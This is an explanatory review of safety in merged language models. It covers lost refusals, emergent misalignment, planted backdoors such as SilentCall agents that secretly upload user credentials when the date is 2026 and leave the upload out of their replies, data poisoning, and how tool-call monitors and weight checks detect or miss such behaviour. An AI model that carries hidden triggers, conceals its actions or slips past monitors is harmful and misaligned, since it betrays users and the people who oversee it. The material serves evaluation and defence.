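| Chat parent | 97.9% | 68.9% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| Expert parent | 48.3% | 71.8% | 64.8% | 53.1% |
| Merge, grid search | 89.3% | 74.1% | 72.7% | 53.7% |
| Merge, tuned on field data only | 79.8% | 73.2% | 61.6% | 52.0% |
| Merge, tuned on field and safety data | 96.0% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 54.2% |

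The three Llama merges score within a point of each other in biology. Their harmful-response rates are 10.7%, 20.2% and 4.0%, so the worst gives harmful responses about five times as often as the best. A publisher who tested only biology would have no reason to choose the safest one. The merge tuned on field data alone gave more harmful answers than the grid-search merge and also scored lower in biology.

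DARE-TIES gave almost the same figures as TIES. SLERP did not follow the pattern for the Llama pair, where tuning on biology data alone raised the share of safe answers from 82.3% to 86.0%. Tuning for a skill therefore does not always reduce safety. The search has no information about refusals, so they can become more or less frequent.

Another test supports this reading. The biology questions used for tuning came from the models themselves. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced them with real questions from medical and biology benchmarks, still with no safety data, the TIES merge rose from 79.8% to 89.7% safe answers, which roughly halved its harmful-response rate. Its biology accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

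### A merge can be less safe than every parent

A merged model can be less safe than its weakest parent, so testing the parents is not enough. In the study's three-parent merges, the parents were Mistral, which gave 91.6% safe answers in this test, WizardMath (a mathematics model), which gave 80.0%, and MAmmoTH, which gave 65.0%. When tuned on field data alone, their TIES merge gave 49.1% and their DARE-TIES merge 48.3%.

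The refusal score shows one way this could happen. If two experts each shift the chat model's score of +2 by −1.5, each expert scores +0.5 and refuses. Adding both task vectors at λ = 1 gives 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the merged model complies. Neither parent's own test would have predicted this. Something similar may explain the 49.1%, though other interactions among the weights could also produce it.

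Both experts in the illustration were safe, but every merge that Hammoud and colleagues tested included OpenBioLLM or MAmmoTH, neither of which gave more than about 65% safe answers. The study shows that one weakly aligned parent can make a merged model less safe. It is not evidence that safe parents alone produce unsafe merges.

### Safety-aware merging

Of the merges in the table, the two with the most safe answers come from what Hammoud and colleagues call safety-aware merging, which treats refusal as one more skill for the search to preserve. It works in four steps:

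1. An "uncensored" model writes 1,000 harmful questions, because the safer parents might refuse to write them.
2. Every parent answers each question. Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals, and the program keeps one at random. It drops any question that no parent refused.
3. The expert parents write and answer 1,000 questions from their own fields.
4. The evolutionary search looks for merge settings under which the merged model is likely to give both the refusals and the expert answers.

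The search combines the two kinds of error in one total:

total error = safety error + α · field error

Here α sets how much the expert answers count. At α = 0.3, the value used for the table, the Llama merge gave 96.0% safe answers and scored 73.6% in biology. At α = 1, it gave 88.9% safe answers and scored 73.4% in biology. Giving biology more weight lowered the share of safe answers by about seven points without improving the biology score.

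The method adjusts only the λs and a few other settings and doesn't train the weights, so it can find a safe mixture only if one exists. Hammoud and colleagues therefore assume that at least one parent is already safe. Even then, the safety-aware merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 13 points below Mistral.

The safety-aware scores may also overstate the models' safety a little, because Llama Guard 2 both chose the refusals that guided the search and judged the finished models. A merge tuned to produce answers that one judge accepts may do less well with another.

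### How small a share can matter

People sometimes merge a chat model with its own base model to reduce the overconfidence that chat training tends to cause. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried this on several model families in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They also measured safety across the whole range of mixtures for two chat models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They used ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark on which a higher score means a safer model.

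| Share of the base model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (chat model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 20% | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 45.9 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 100% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Most of the damage, and all of it for Qwen, came in the first tenth of λ's range. The refusal score is a poor guide here because it changes linearly with λ, and so predicts a small loss for a small λ.

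Ordinary skill tests would not have revealed a problem. Gemma's SLERP merge with 10% of the base model mixed in scored 76.2% on a test of following instructions, compared with 77.1% for the chat model. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, the merge scored 41.4%, compared with 39.8% for the chat model.

Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge also changed little, rising from 56.4% to 58.3% for Gemma and from 58.4% to 62.1% for Qwen. This fits a common view that safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold knowledge and removes little of it.

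Hu and colleagues argue that these merges create no new risk, because none is less safe than a base model that anyone can already download. But Qwen's merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below the base model's 60.3, though the gap may be noise. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a company about to deploy a merge, because users will expect the merge to behave like a chat model. Hu and colleagues also say any such merge needs thorough safety testing before use.

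The ToxiGen figures show that a safety-related behaviour can drop sharply at a mixing weight most people would consider cautious. ToxiGen does not measure refusals, so the figures may not apply to harmful requests.

### Two kinds of safety training in one merge

In July 2026, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues tested a version of the idea that choosing parents that both had safety training avoids these problems (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*). They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, and fine-tuned two copies for different safety jobs.

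The researchers trained one copy to state how harmful a prompt is, using CARES, a benchmark of medical prompts with four levels of harmfulness. They trained the other copy to refuse, using WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples built around jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. They then merged the two copies with equal weights, using four methods.

They later repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples, to match the grading model. Where a cell below holds two figures, the second comes from this rerun.

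| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% / 0.4% | 88.0% / 77.0% | 73.8% / 69.1% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% / 10.5% | 81.1% / 58.8% | 81.0% / 81.9% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% / 10.5% | 81.2% / 58.8% | 80.5% / 81.9% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% / 0.4% | 82.2% / 69.2% | 74.3% / 79.1% |
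| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% / 20.0% | 85.3% / 29.2% | 72.9% / 92.4% |

In the main run, all four merges kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of the grading ability. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 12.9% suggests that the merged models often failed to give a usable level. Equal weights did not give the merged models anything close to an equal mix of the parents' abilities.

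These merges would have passed a standard refusal test, because they refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, far more than the original chat model did. But a company that wanted a model to sort medical questions by risk would have received one that could no longer do so. The merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

#### The size of the task vectors

The two fine-tunes changed the weights in almost unrelated directions rather than opposite ones. Choudhary and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two task vectors (the weight changes from each fine-tune) and found it was 0.011. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones.

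The two task vectors differed greatly in size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. In each block of layers, the refusal model's task vector measured between 0.84 and 1.41, and the grading model's between 0.20 and 0.35. Refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading model's training had.

TIES is especially sensitive to such a gap because it keeps the larger of two conflicting changes. If refusal training lowers a weight by 0.005 and grading training raises it by 0.001, TIES discards the increase. In the experiment, TIES kept the refusal model's change in 73.5% of these conflicts.

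Merge recipes that name different methods can produce nearly the same model. SLERP, for example, behaved almost exactly like linear averaging because the fine-tuned weights were very close to the original model's. The angle between them fell below the threshold where MergeKit switches to linear interpolation.

#### What the rerun supports

The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model, which might have explained why its weights changed more. In the matched rerun, the share of weights that refusal training changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. If the size of the changes fully explained the loss of grading ability, that ability should have come back.

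It did so only in part, and only for DARE-TIES, which reached 20.0% on grading and kept 29.2% of refusals. Under linear averaging, SLERP and TIES, grading stayed as poor as before. Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as causal support for their account, but note that the smaller refusal model was also worse at refusing. For linear averaging, the evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because halving a finely balanced set of changes may break it, whatever the other parent contains. The decisive test, which they leave to future work, would rescale both task vectors to the same size before merging.

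They also looked for the cause inside the network. They switched off some of each model's 104 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, to find a minimal set that the model needed. Of the 30 heads that only the grading model needed, 13 were still necessary in the linear merge and 20 in the SLERP merge. Those two merges have nearly the same weights and scores, so the difference suggests that the exact counts are unreliable. More usefully, the researchers observed that heads could stay in place while the ability that depended on them disappeared.

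These results come from one model with a billion weights, one pair of tasks and one mixing ratio. Larger models may have more room for both abilities. The experiment does show that knowing only that both parents had safety training is not enough to predict what a merge will do.

### Merges that kept or restored refusals

Other experiments are much more reassuring. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models, including two sizes of Llama 2, separately on five ordinary tasks in general instruction, coding and mathematics. For each chat model, they merged the five resulting models in all ten possible pairs. They then tested the merges with plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. The Llama 2 merges had a harmful-response rate of 0%.

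The rates for the other four model families were close to zero. Zhe and colleagues' table lists them as up to 0.04 without a unit, which could mean 4% or 0.04%. They conclude that merging did not significantly weaken the refusals. However, they mainly study requests worded to defeat refusals, which the same kinds of merge resisted much less well.

The conditions were favourable because the parents all came from safety-trained chat models, the fine-tuning was light (one pass through the data), and each parent refused nearly everything before the merge. Merging these parents was harmless, at least for plain requests. The study by Hammoud and colleagues lacked such safe parents.

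Merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks, then merged each result with the chat model it came from. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary conversations between patients and doctors raised its harmful-response rate on AdvBench from 0% to 30.06%. A linear merge with the original model lowered the rate to 0.32% without making its medical answers worse.

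For the refusal score, this merge reverses the opening illustration. It starts from the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 and moves back towards the safe model at λ = 0. It works if refusals return before the model loses its new skill.

The repair was less complete with other methods and models. The medical model's harmful-response rate on AdvBench was still 5.61% after merging with DARE and 5.76% with SLERP. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on HEx-PHI, a harder test, fell only from 12.42% to 11.11%. The unmodified Qwen model already had a rate of 9.09% on that test, so there was little safety to restore.

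Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, used merging as a substitute for safety training. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two complete task vectors to the base model, one from an expert model and one from a safety-trained chat model. They applied it to medical and financial versions of Llama 3.

The medical expert model gave safe answers to 67.8% of a BeaverTails test set, while the merged model did so for 99.67%. Average accuracy on medical benchmarks was 61.37% before merging and 61.33% after. A conventional kind of safety training raised the medical expert model's share of safe answers to 89.55% at best and lowered its medical accuracy. The financial merge did about as well as the medical one.

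The same MergeAlign recipe failed when it was used to merge Qwen2.5's mathematics model with its chat model. The result was less safe and worse at mathematics, while the code merge became safer with little loss of skill. Each new pair of parent models therefore still needs a test, even when the formula and the model family stay the same.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is that Zhe and colleagues merged models that all refused harmful requests, whereas Hammoud and colleagues included some that often did not. An evaluator cannot tell from a parent model's description whether it will refuse such requests. The medical model that Farn and colleagues trained on patients' questions would have looked harmless on any model card, but it complied with nearly a third of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After training on the same conversations, Google's Gemma-2-2B complied with 1.41%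 and Qwen with 0.77%. Each parent therefore needs its own test, as Hammoud and colleagues also recommend.

The mixing weights matter just as much, and so does the model from which the formula measures the changes. Both MergeAlign and the biology merges in the first table combined Llama 3's chat model with a medical version of Llama 3. Write θ₀ for the base model, τ_chat for the change made by chat and safety training, and τ_med for the difference between the medical model and the base. MergeAlign computes

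θ₀ + τ_chat + τ_med

and so keeps the whole of the safety training. Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base of the merge. The expert's task vector is then τ_med − τ_chat, and the plain merge formula gives

θ₀ + τ_chat + λ(τ_med − τ_chat) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ_chat + λτ_med

Every increase in λ now removes some of the safety training. If the base model's refusal score is −1, chat training adds 3 and medical training adds nothing, this merge scores −0.4 at λ = 0.8, as in the opening example. MergeAlign scores +2. TIES and DARE use a more complicated calculation, but they start from the same difference.

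The two studies used different medical models, prompts and versions of Llama Guard, so the algebra may not explain the whole gap between their results. A comparison within the MergeAlign study avoids that problem, because Thakkar and colleagues also merged the same parents with SLERP, which reduces one model's share as it increases the other's. On BeaverTails, 95.46% of the SLERP merge's answers were safe, compared with 99.67% for MergeAlign. In a separate comparison, 88.5% of answers were safe from a SLERP merge with 70% of the chat model, and 79.4% from one with 70% of the medical model. Those two merges differed by half a point in medical accuracy.

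It is less clear how much tuning for a skill contributes to the loss of safety. Farn and colleagues also chose λ by performance on the task, with no safety data, and still recovered most of Llama 3's refusals. They varied only λ, and every value gave a model on the line between a safe model and a modified copy of it. The searches that lost the most safety had more settings to vary and used parent models that differed more in safety. When many mixtures are equally skilled but only some of them refuse, choosing by skill score does not ensure that the chosen model refuses.

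The tests also differ in difficulty, which can make the same merge look safe or unsafe. After the DARE merge, the medical model from Farn and colleagues complied with 5.61% of AdvBench prompts and 23.41% of HEx-PHI prompts. The medical expert model in the MergeAlign study gave safe answers to 67.8% of BeaverTails prompts but to only 29.74% of a set written by people trying to provoke harmful answers. A different judge scored that set, which may account for part of the gap. A 0% compliance rate on plain requests is a good result, but these are mostly the requests a model is least likely to get wrong. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

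### Faults that a refusal test does not measure

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause broad misconduct, even in response to harmless requests. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes chat models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. They also behaved differently from models trained simply to comply with harmful requests, so a refusal test is a poor way to find them. Someone could merge a coding model with this fault for its useful skills, and none of the merging experiments described above checked whether such a fault survives. Depending on the mixing weight, the fault might become too weak to notice or remain intact, just as the jailbreak refusals survived but the harm grading did not. An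 evaluator would have to ask the coding parent and the merged model the same open-ended, harmless questions and check both sets of answers for unprompted misconduct.

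## Can a model pass ordinary tests and still hide harmful behaviour?

A model can pass every ordinary test and still hide harmful behaviour if that behaviour depends on a condition the tests leave out. An evaluator can find lost refusals in ordinary use by asking the right questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves like a clean one until the trigger appears. In September 2026, researchers described agents that handled ordinary requests correctly but, when the system date was in 2026, also sent the user's login details to an outside address. Scores on four common benchmarks for safety and truthfulness did not distinguish these agents from clean ones.

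### Why an average misses a rare condition

A benchmark gives a model a fixed list of prompts and averages the results. If a share p of the prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model's harmful-response rate on the whole list is

p · r_trigger + (1 − p) · r_normal

where r_trigger is its rate on prompts with the trigger and r_normal is its rate on the others. The people who write a public benchmark don't know the trigger, so p is usually zero and only r_normal is left. Whoever planted the backdoor has every reason to keep r_normal the same as a clean model's.

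Suppose a clean model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a backdoored model complies with 2% when the trigger is absent and with all of them when it is present. On 1,000 harmful requests without the trigger, each model should give about 20 harmful answers. If one of those requests happened to contain the trigger, the backdoored model would give about 21, and an evaluator would not treat the extra answer as evidence of a backdoor.

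A longer list of similar requests has the same weakness. To find a backdoor, an evaluator has to vary conditions such as the date, language, topic and available tools, and look at individual failures as well as the average.

### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, to Hugging Face in 2023. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the model answered "Yuri Gagarin", but it answered other questions normally. The account was called "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page included a warning that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not reveal the planted falsehood.

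Huynh and Hardouin tested both versions on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, and found a difference of 0.1% in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because giving a false answer about the moon landing has no obvious effect on a hate speech test. A history teacher who tried the chatbot might have found the fault within minutes. Huynh and Hardouin's company was also about to launch a product for proving where models come from, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. Still, a test can only reveal a fault that affects the model's answers to the test questions.

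A year later, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that such behaviour can survive safety training. Their models produced harmful text in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt, both before and after that training. Larger models were more likely to keep the behaviour. Safety training as the publisher's last step therefore does not guarantee that a parent model is free of backdoors.

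### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

A publisher may not know that its model contains a backdoor. Developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can post documents written to plant one. A common assumption was that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and elsewhere tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a certain phrase and respond normally otherwise.

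The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, and extra clean text gave almost no protection.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even when they ended with a similar phrase, so an evaluator who guessed almost the right phrase would have seen no sign of the trigger.

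These results do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a finished chat model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and in one experiment continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived later training, but they planted them after the first stage. Anthropic also describes the backdoors in the joint study as simple, with low-stakes effects. The fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to someone choosing parent models for a merge, because a hobbyist who trains in good faith on a large public dataset could pass on a backdoor from a small number of bad examples.

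### SilentCall

Agents act through tool calls, structured instructions that the surrounding software carries out, for example by running commands on the user's computer. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoored agents based on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

The agents did software tasks. If the system message gave a year before 2026, they made the tool call the task required. If it gave 2026, they usually made the same call and added another to upload the user's credentials. The upload address did not exist, and no experiment touched a real system.

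Pallakonda and colleagues gave each agent the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only the year. They also trained a clean control for each model size, using the same method and conversations but leaving out the harmful examples.

| Model | Correct tool calls, earlier year | Harmful call, earlier year | Harmful call, 2026 | Replies mentioning the harmful call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
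| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0% |

The backdoored agents performed slightly better than the controls on ordinary tasks, so a user comparing them on real work might have preferred the harmful ones. Two further versions at each size had extra training and made the harmful call on 99.7% to 99.9% of triggered requests.

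The figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. No reply mentioned the upload under this setting, and with random sampling fewer than 0.4% did. The training caused this omission. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the unmodified model's context, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. When the backdoored agents made the harmful call, they also made the correct one 95% to 97% of the time. The user would have received the finished work and an accurate-looking summary of it.

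#### Why the benchmarks did not help

The three backdoored 8B versions averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the unmodified model on 18 benchmarks. The 4B versions averaged about six points below it, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that the clean control scored similarly to the backdoored agents.

Four of the benchmarks concern safety or truthfulness. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, the backdoored 8B model and its control scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, the backdoored models scored higher than the control. On BBQ, there was a sizeable gap only at the 8B size, and because the researchers had only one control run, they could not rule out chance.

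All four benchmarks score written answers, while the harm in SilentCall happens in a tool call. Even a benchmark prompt with the right date would not have revealed it unless the model had a tool to call and someone checked the calls.

An evaluator would have caught this backdoor by giving the agent a realistic task in 2026, with the true date in the system message, and logging every tool call, but the same test would have missed a trigger set for 2027. Pallakonda and colleagues chose a date as the trigger because it is simple, and they note that a region, an account or a topic could work equally well.

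Some attempts failed to produce a hidden backdoor. In 161 training runs on the 4B model, no run with fewer than 750 harmful examples succeeded, and some of the models that learned the harmful call also made it on more than 10% of requests without the trigger. Ordinary tests that log tool calls would expose those models. The training records would not have shown which runs succeeded. In one group of four runs with almost identical training error, the share of requests with the trigger that produced the harmful call ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

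### What did detect SilentCall

Three methods separated the backdoored agents from the clean ones: sampling at high temperature, comparing the weights with those of a clean control, and checking tool calls before they run.

#### Sampling at high temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score s, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how the program turns scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to

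e^(s/T)

A temperature close to zero gives greedy decoding. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores, so the program picks unlikely tokens more often.

Suppose that, without the trigger, the token that would begin the harmful call scores 8 points below the best token. At a sampling temperature of 1, it is e⁻⁸ times as likely as the best token, or about 0.03%. At a temperature of 2, this rises to e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. In a clean model that never saw the call in training, the gap might be 40 points, and even at a temperature of 2 the ratio would be about two in a billion. This example is simplified, since a real call consists of many tokens, but it explains why raising the temperature can bring out a planted behaviour without the trigger.

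Pallakonda and colleagues sampled repeatedly from each model on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The table gives the share of responses that contained the harmful call.

| Temperature | 4B, backdoored | 8B, backdoored | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.04% | 2.54% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.96% | 4.12% | 0% |

At temperature 2.0, all six backdoored versions made the call in between 2.06% and 4.12% of trials. The controls never made the call in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures. The test needs only the weights and a way to run them, so anyone who has downloaded a model can try it.

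An evaluator would have a harder job than the researchers, who knew the harmful command and searched for its exact text. High temperature also makes an agent worse at ordinary tool calls. One of the 8B versions made the correct tool call 89.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 2.0. An evaluator who doesn't know what the planted call looks like would therefore have to pick it out from many calls that are merely wrong. The researchers suggest using an automatic classifier for this, but have not tested it on other harmful calls.

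#### Comparing the weights with a clean control

Fine-tuning always changes weights, so the researchers tested whether a suspect model had changed more than it should have. For each tensor, they compared the original and fine-tuned weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two models in the share of weights below any given cut-off. A value of 0.01 means that this largest difference is one percentage point.

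They summarised each model by its largest value. For the 4B models, this was 0.0030 for the clean control and 0.0067 for the backdoored version. For the 8B models, the values were 0.0280 and 0.0410. The backdoored model had moved further in both cases, even when the researchers compared versions with equal amounts of training.

However, the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no single threshold would have sorted the four models correctly. An evaluator can interpret these distances only by comparing the suspect model with a matched control, which requires the suspect's training method and a clean copy of its data. For a merged model, the evaluator would need both for every parent, and few publishers supply them. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on ordinary prompts. The backdoored 8B model differed moderately from its control,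 but the backdoored 4B model hardly differed from its own. Other methods search inside a model for signs of a trigger and don't need a matched control.

#### Checking each tool call

The third method examines what the agent is about to do rather than the model's weights. A small classifier with 66 million weights rates every tool call as safe, warning or critical. If it rates a call as critical, a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

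On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every harmful one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With Qwen3.5-2B as the second stage, the monitor still caught every harmful call, and false alarms fell to 1.73%. The average delay was about half a second per call. A smaller second-stage model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, let through two harmful calls that the classifier had flagged, so adding a second stage can make detection worse if its model is too weak.

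A false-alarm rate of 1.73% is low, but an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still set off three or four false alarms. Users who see false alarms every day may start to approve everything.

The perfect detection rate calls for more caution, because all the harmful calls in the test contained the same command, placed in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but the command uploaded credentials to an unknown address, a fairly obvious kind of harm. A backdoor that deleted the wrong file, or added a security weakness to a program the user had asked for, might look much more like ordinary work.

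The same limit applies to the whole study, which covers one harmful command, one trigger and two sizes of one model family. One example is enough to show that benchmarks can miss such a backdoor completely, but not how often the three detectors would work on other backdoors. The experiments also do not cover merging a backdoored agent with another model.

### Why merging can weaken a backdoor

Merging can remove a backdoor by accident. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a planted behaviour as a task vector of its own: the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model trained for the same task. The task vector of a backdoored parent is then

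τ = τ_clean + τ_backdoor

and the merge formula multiplies both parts by λ. In an equal average of N parents, only 1/N of the backdoor remains.

A score like the earlier refusal score shows the effect. Suppose the planted behaviour appears when a model's score on a triggered prompt is positive. A clean model scores −1, and the full backdoor adds 3.5. If the other parents have no effect on the score, the merged model scores

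−1 + 3.5/N

This is +0.75 with two parents and +0.17 with three, so the backdoor still works. With four parents it is −0.13, and the backdoor stops working. The backdoored parent's useful skills shrink in the same proportion, and so does any safety training that only one parent received.

This calculation applies to averaging. TIES instead discards the weaker side where the parents' changes conflict, so a large backdoor change in one parent could enter at full strength even if the merge has many other parents.

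*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes dilution as a deliberate defence. The user averages a suspect model with several others from public sources. Those models may also contain backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or which model is unsafe.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tests this defence against a backdoor of its own. The trigger worked 91.67% of the time in a merge of two models and more than 87.5% of the time in a merge of three, but the rate had fallen to 0% by seven models. A typical merge of two or three models would therefore have kept the backdoor. According to the paper, the backdoor had not been strengthened against averaging.

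### Backdoors that survive merging

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary backdoor with one designed to survive merging. They placed each in a version of Llama-3-8B and merged it with two clean models trained for other tasks. Before the merge, both backdoors worked on every triggered prompt. The table shows how often they worked afterwards, across the three tasks. Like DARE, the merge methods Breadcrumbs and DELLA discard some of each parent's changes.

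| Merge method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor designed for merging |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors added with the plain formula | 0% | 100% |
| Breadcrumbs | 0% | 91.8–92.6% |
| DARE | 0% | 94.0–94.6% |
| DELLA | 0% | 95.4–96.8% |

The designed backdoor also worked every time in merges of up to six models. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the model output a fixed word. Under the plain formula, the backdoored merge's accuracy without the trigger was 74.4%, 84.6% and 84.8% on the three tasks, compared with 77.8%, 84.6% and 85.8% for a merge of clean parents. An evaluator without a clean merge for comparison would have no reason to find the backdoored merge's scores suspicious.

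Merging with more parents gives some protection against a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive merging. It gives much less against one that was, and an evaluator cannot tell in advance which kind a parent might contain. When Yuan and colleagues gave the backdoored parent a very small mixing weight, the backdoor mostly stopped working, but the merged model also mostly lost the skill that parent was meant to add.

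Attempts to clean up the finished merge had mixed results. After further fine-tuning on a few hundred clean examples, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. Using another model to rephrase each prompt sometimes removed the trigger, which lowered the rate to between 38% and 45%. Comparing each output token with one from a second model stopped the fixed word completely, but reduced accuracy on one ordinary task from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor was designed to give the wrong label instead of a fixed word, it still worked about 70% of the time.

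Researchers have also worked on defences for merged image models. Pawlak and colleagues trained a model with a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, and subtracted its vector from the merge. They report that this weakens other unknown backdoors, because many of them exploit the same weaknesses in the shared base model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, object that editing the weights directly often fails to remove a backdoor without substantially reducing ordinary accuracy, and propose training a corrective task vector instead.

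Neither defence is as well established for language models. Yuan and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor designed for merged image models in Llama, and it did not work even before the merge. If the attacks do not carry over from image models to language models, the defences may not either.

An evaluator needs to test the merged checkpoint itself, even if its parent models passed the same tests. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined models that each refused most harmful requests and produced merged models that complied with most of them.

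### Laboratory results and public cases

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers made and tested themselves. Pallakonda and colleagues share their backdoored weights only with verified researchers, and Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data. Yuan and colleagues merged their backdoored model with public ones, including an Nvidia mathematics model, but in their own experiment.

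PoisonGPT is a model with deliberately altered weights that was uploaded to Hugging Face. Its makers meant it as a demonstration and announced it themselves, which led Hugging Face to disable the repository. The case shows that such a model can reach a public site, but not that anyone would have noticed it without the announcement.

The malicious repositories investigators found on Hugging Face in November 2026 relied on chat templates and Python files, which a person can read. The scan that found the templates would have missed a SilentCall agent, whose harmful instruction exists only in the weights. The known public cases therefore partly reflect what people can search for.

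None of these studies measured how many public models contain a backdoor, so the damage a backdoor could do is a better guide than its likelihood to how much checking a model needs. For an agent that can read passwords and run commands, an average delay of half a second per tool call is worth accepting even if backdoors are very rare. A chat model with no tools cannot upload anything, but when triggered it could still give a false answer or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

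## What does a behavioural evaluation of the checkpoint involve?

A behavioural evaluation runs a model on chosen inputs and scores what it does. For a merged model, running the same inputs on the parent models helps show whether a fault came from the merge or from a parent. Scoring is difficult because automatic judges can disagree widely about the same answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight automatic judges scored the same 900 answers, and one labelled 1.0% of them as compliance with a harmful request while another labelled 24.8%.

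Suppose a clinic wants an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions. It has downloaded a merge of a general chat model and a medical model, both fine-tuned from the same base. The assistant will be able to look up a patient's appointments and send messages to a nurse. The evaluation has seven steps:

1. Describe the deployment and the harm it could do.
2. Isolate the test machine.
3. Fix the exact model and settings.
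4. Run the same tests on the merge, its parents and the base model.
5. Score the answers.
6. Read the failures by hand.
7. Compare the results with limits chosen beforehand.

### From possible harms to tests

The clinic first lists who will use the assistant and what could go wrong. The assistant might give a patient the wrong dose, or advise that chest pain can wait until Monday. Someone in crisis might ask it for a way to harm themselves. It might refuse to tell a parent who urgently needs to know how much of a medicine is dangerous for a toddler. It could also reveal another patient's appointments, or send the nurse a message that nobody asked for.

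A standard refusal benchmark covers only the request about self-harm, and benchmarks don't always make their coverage clear. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they were meant to uncover. The clinic will therefore have to write some of its own tests.

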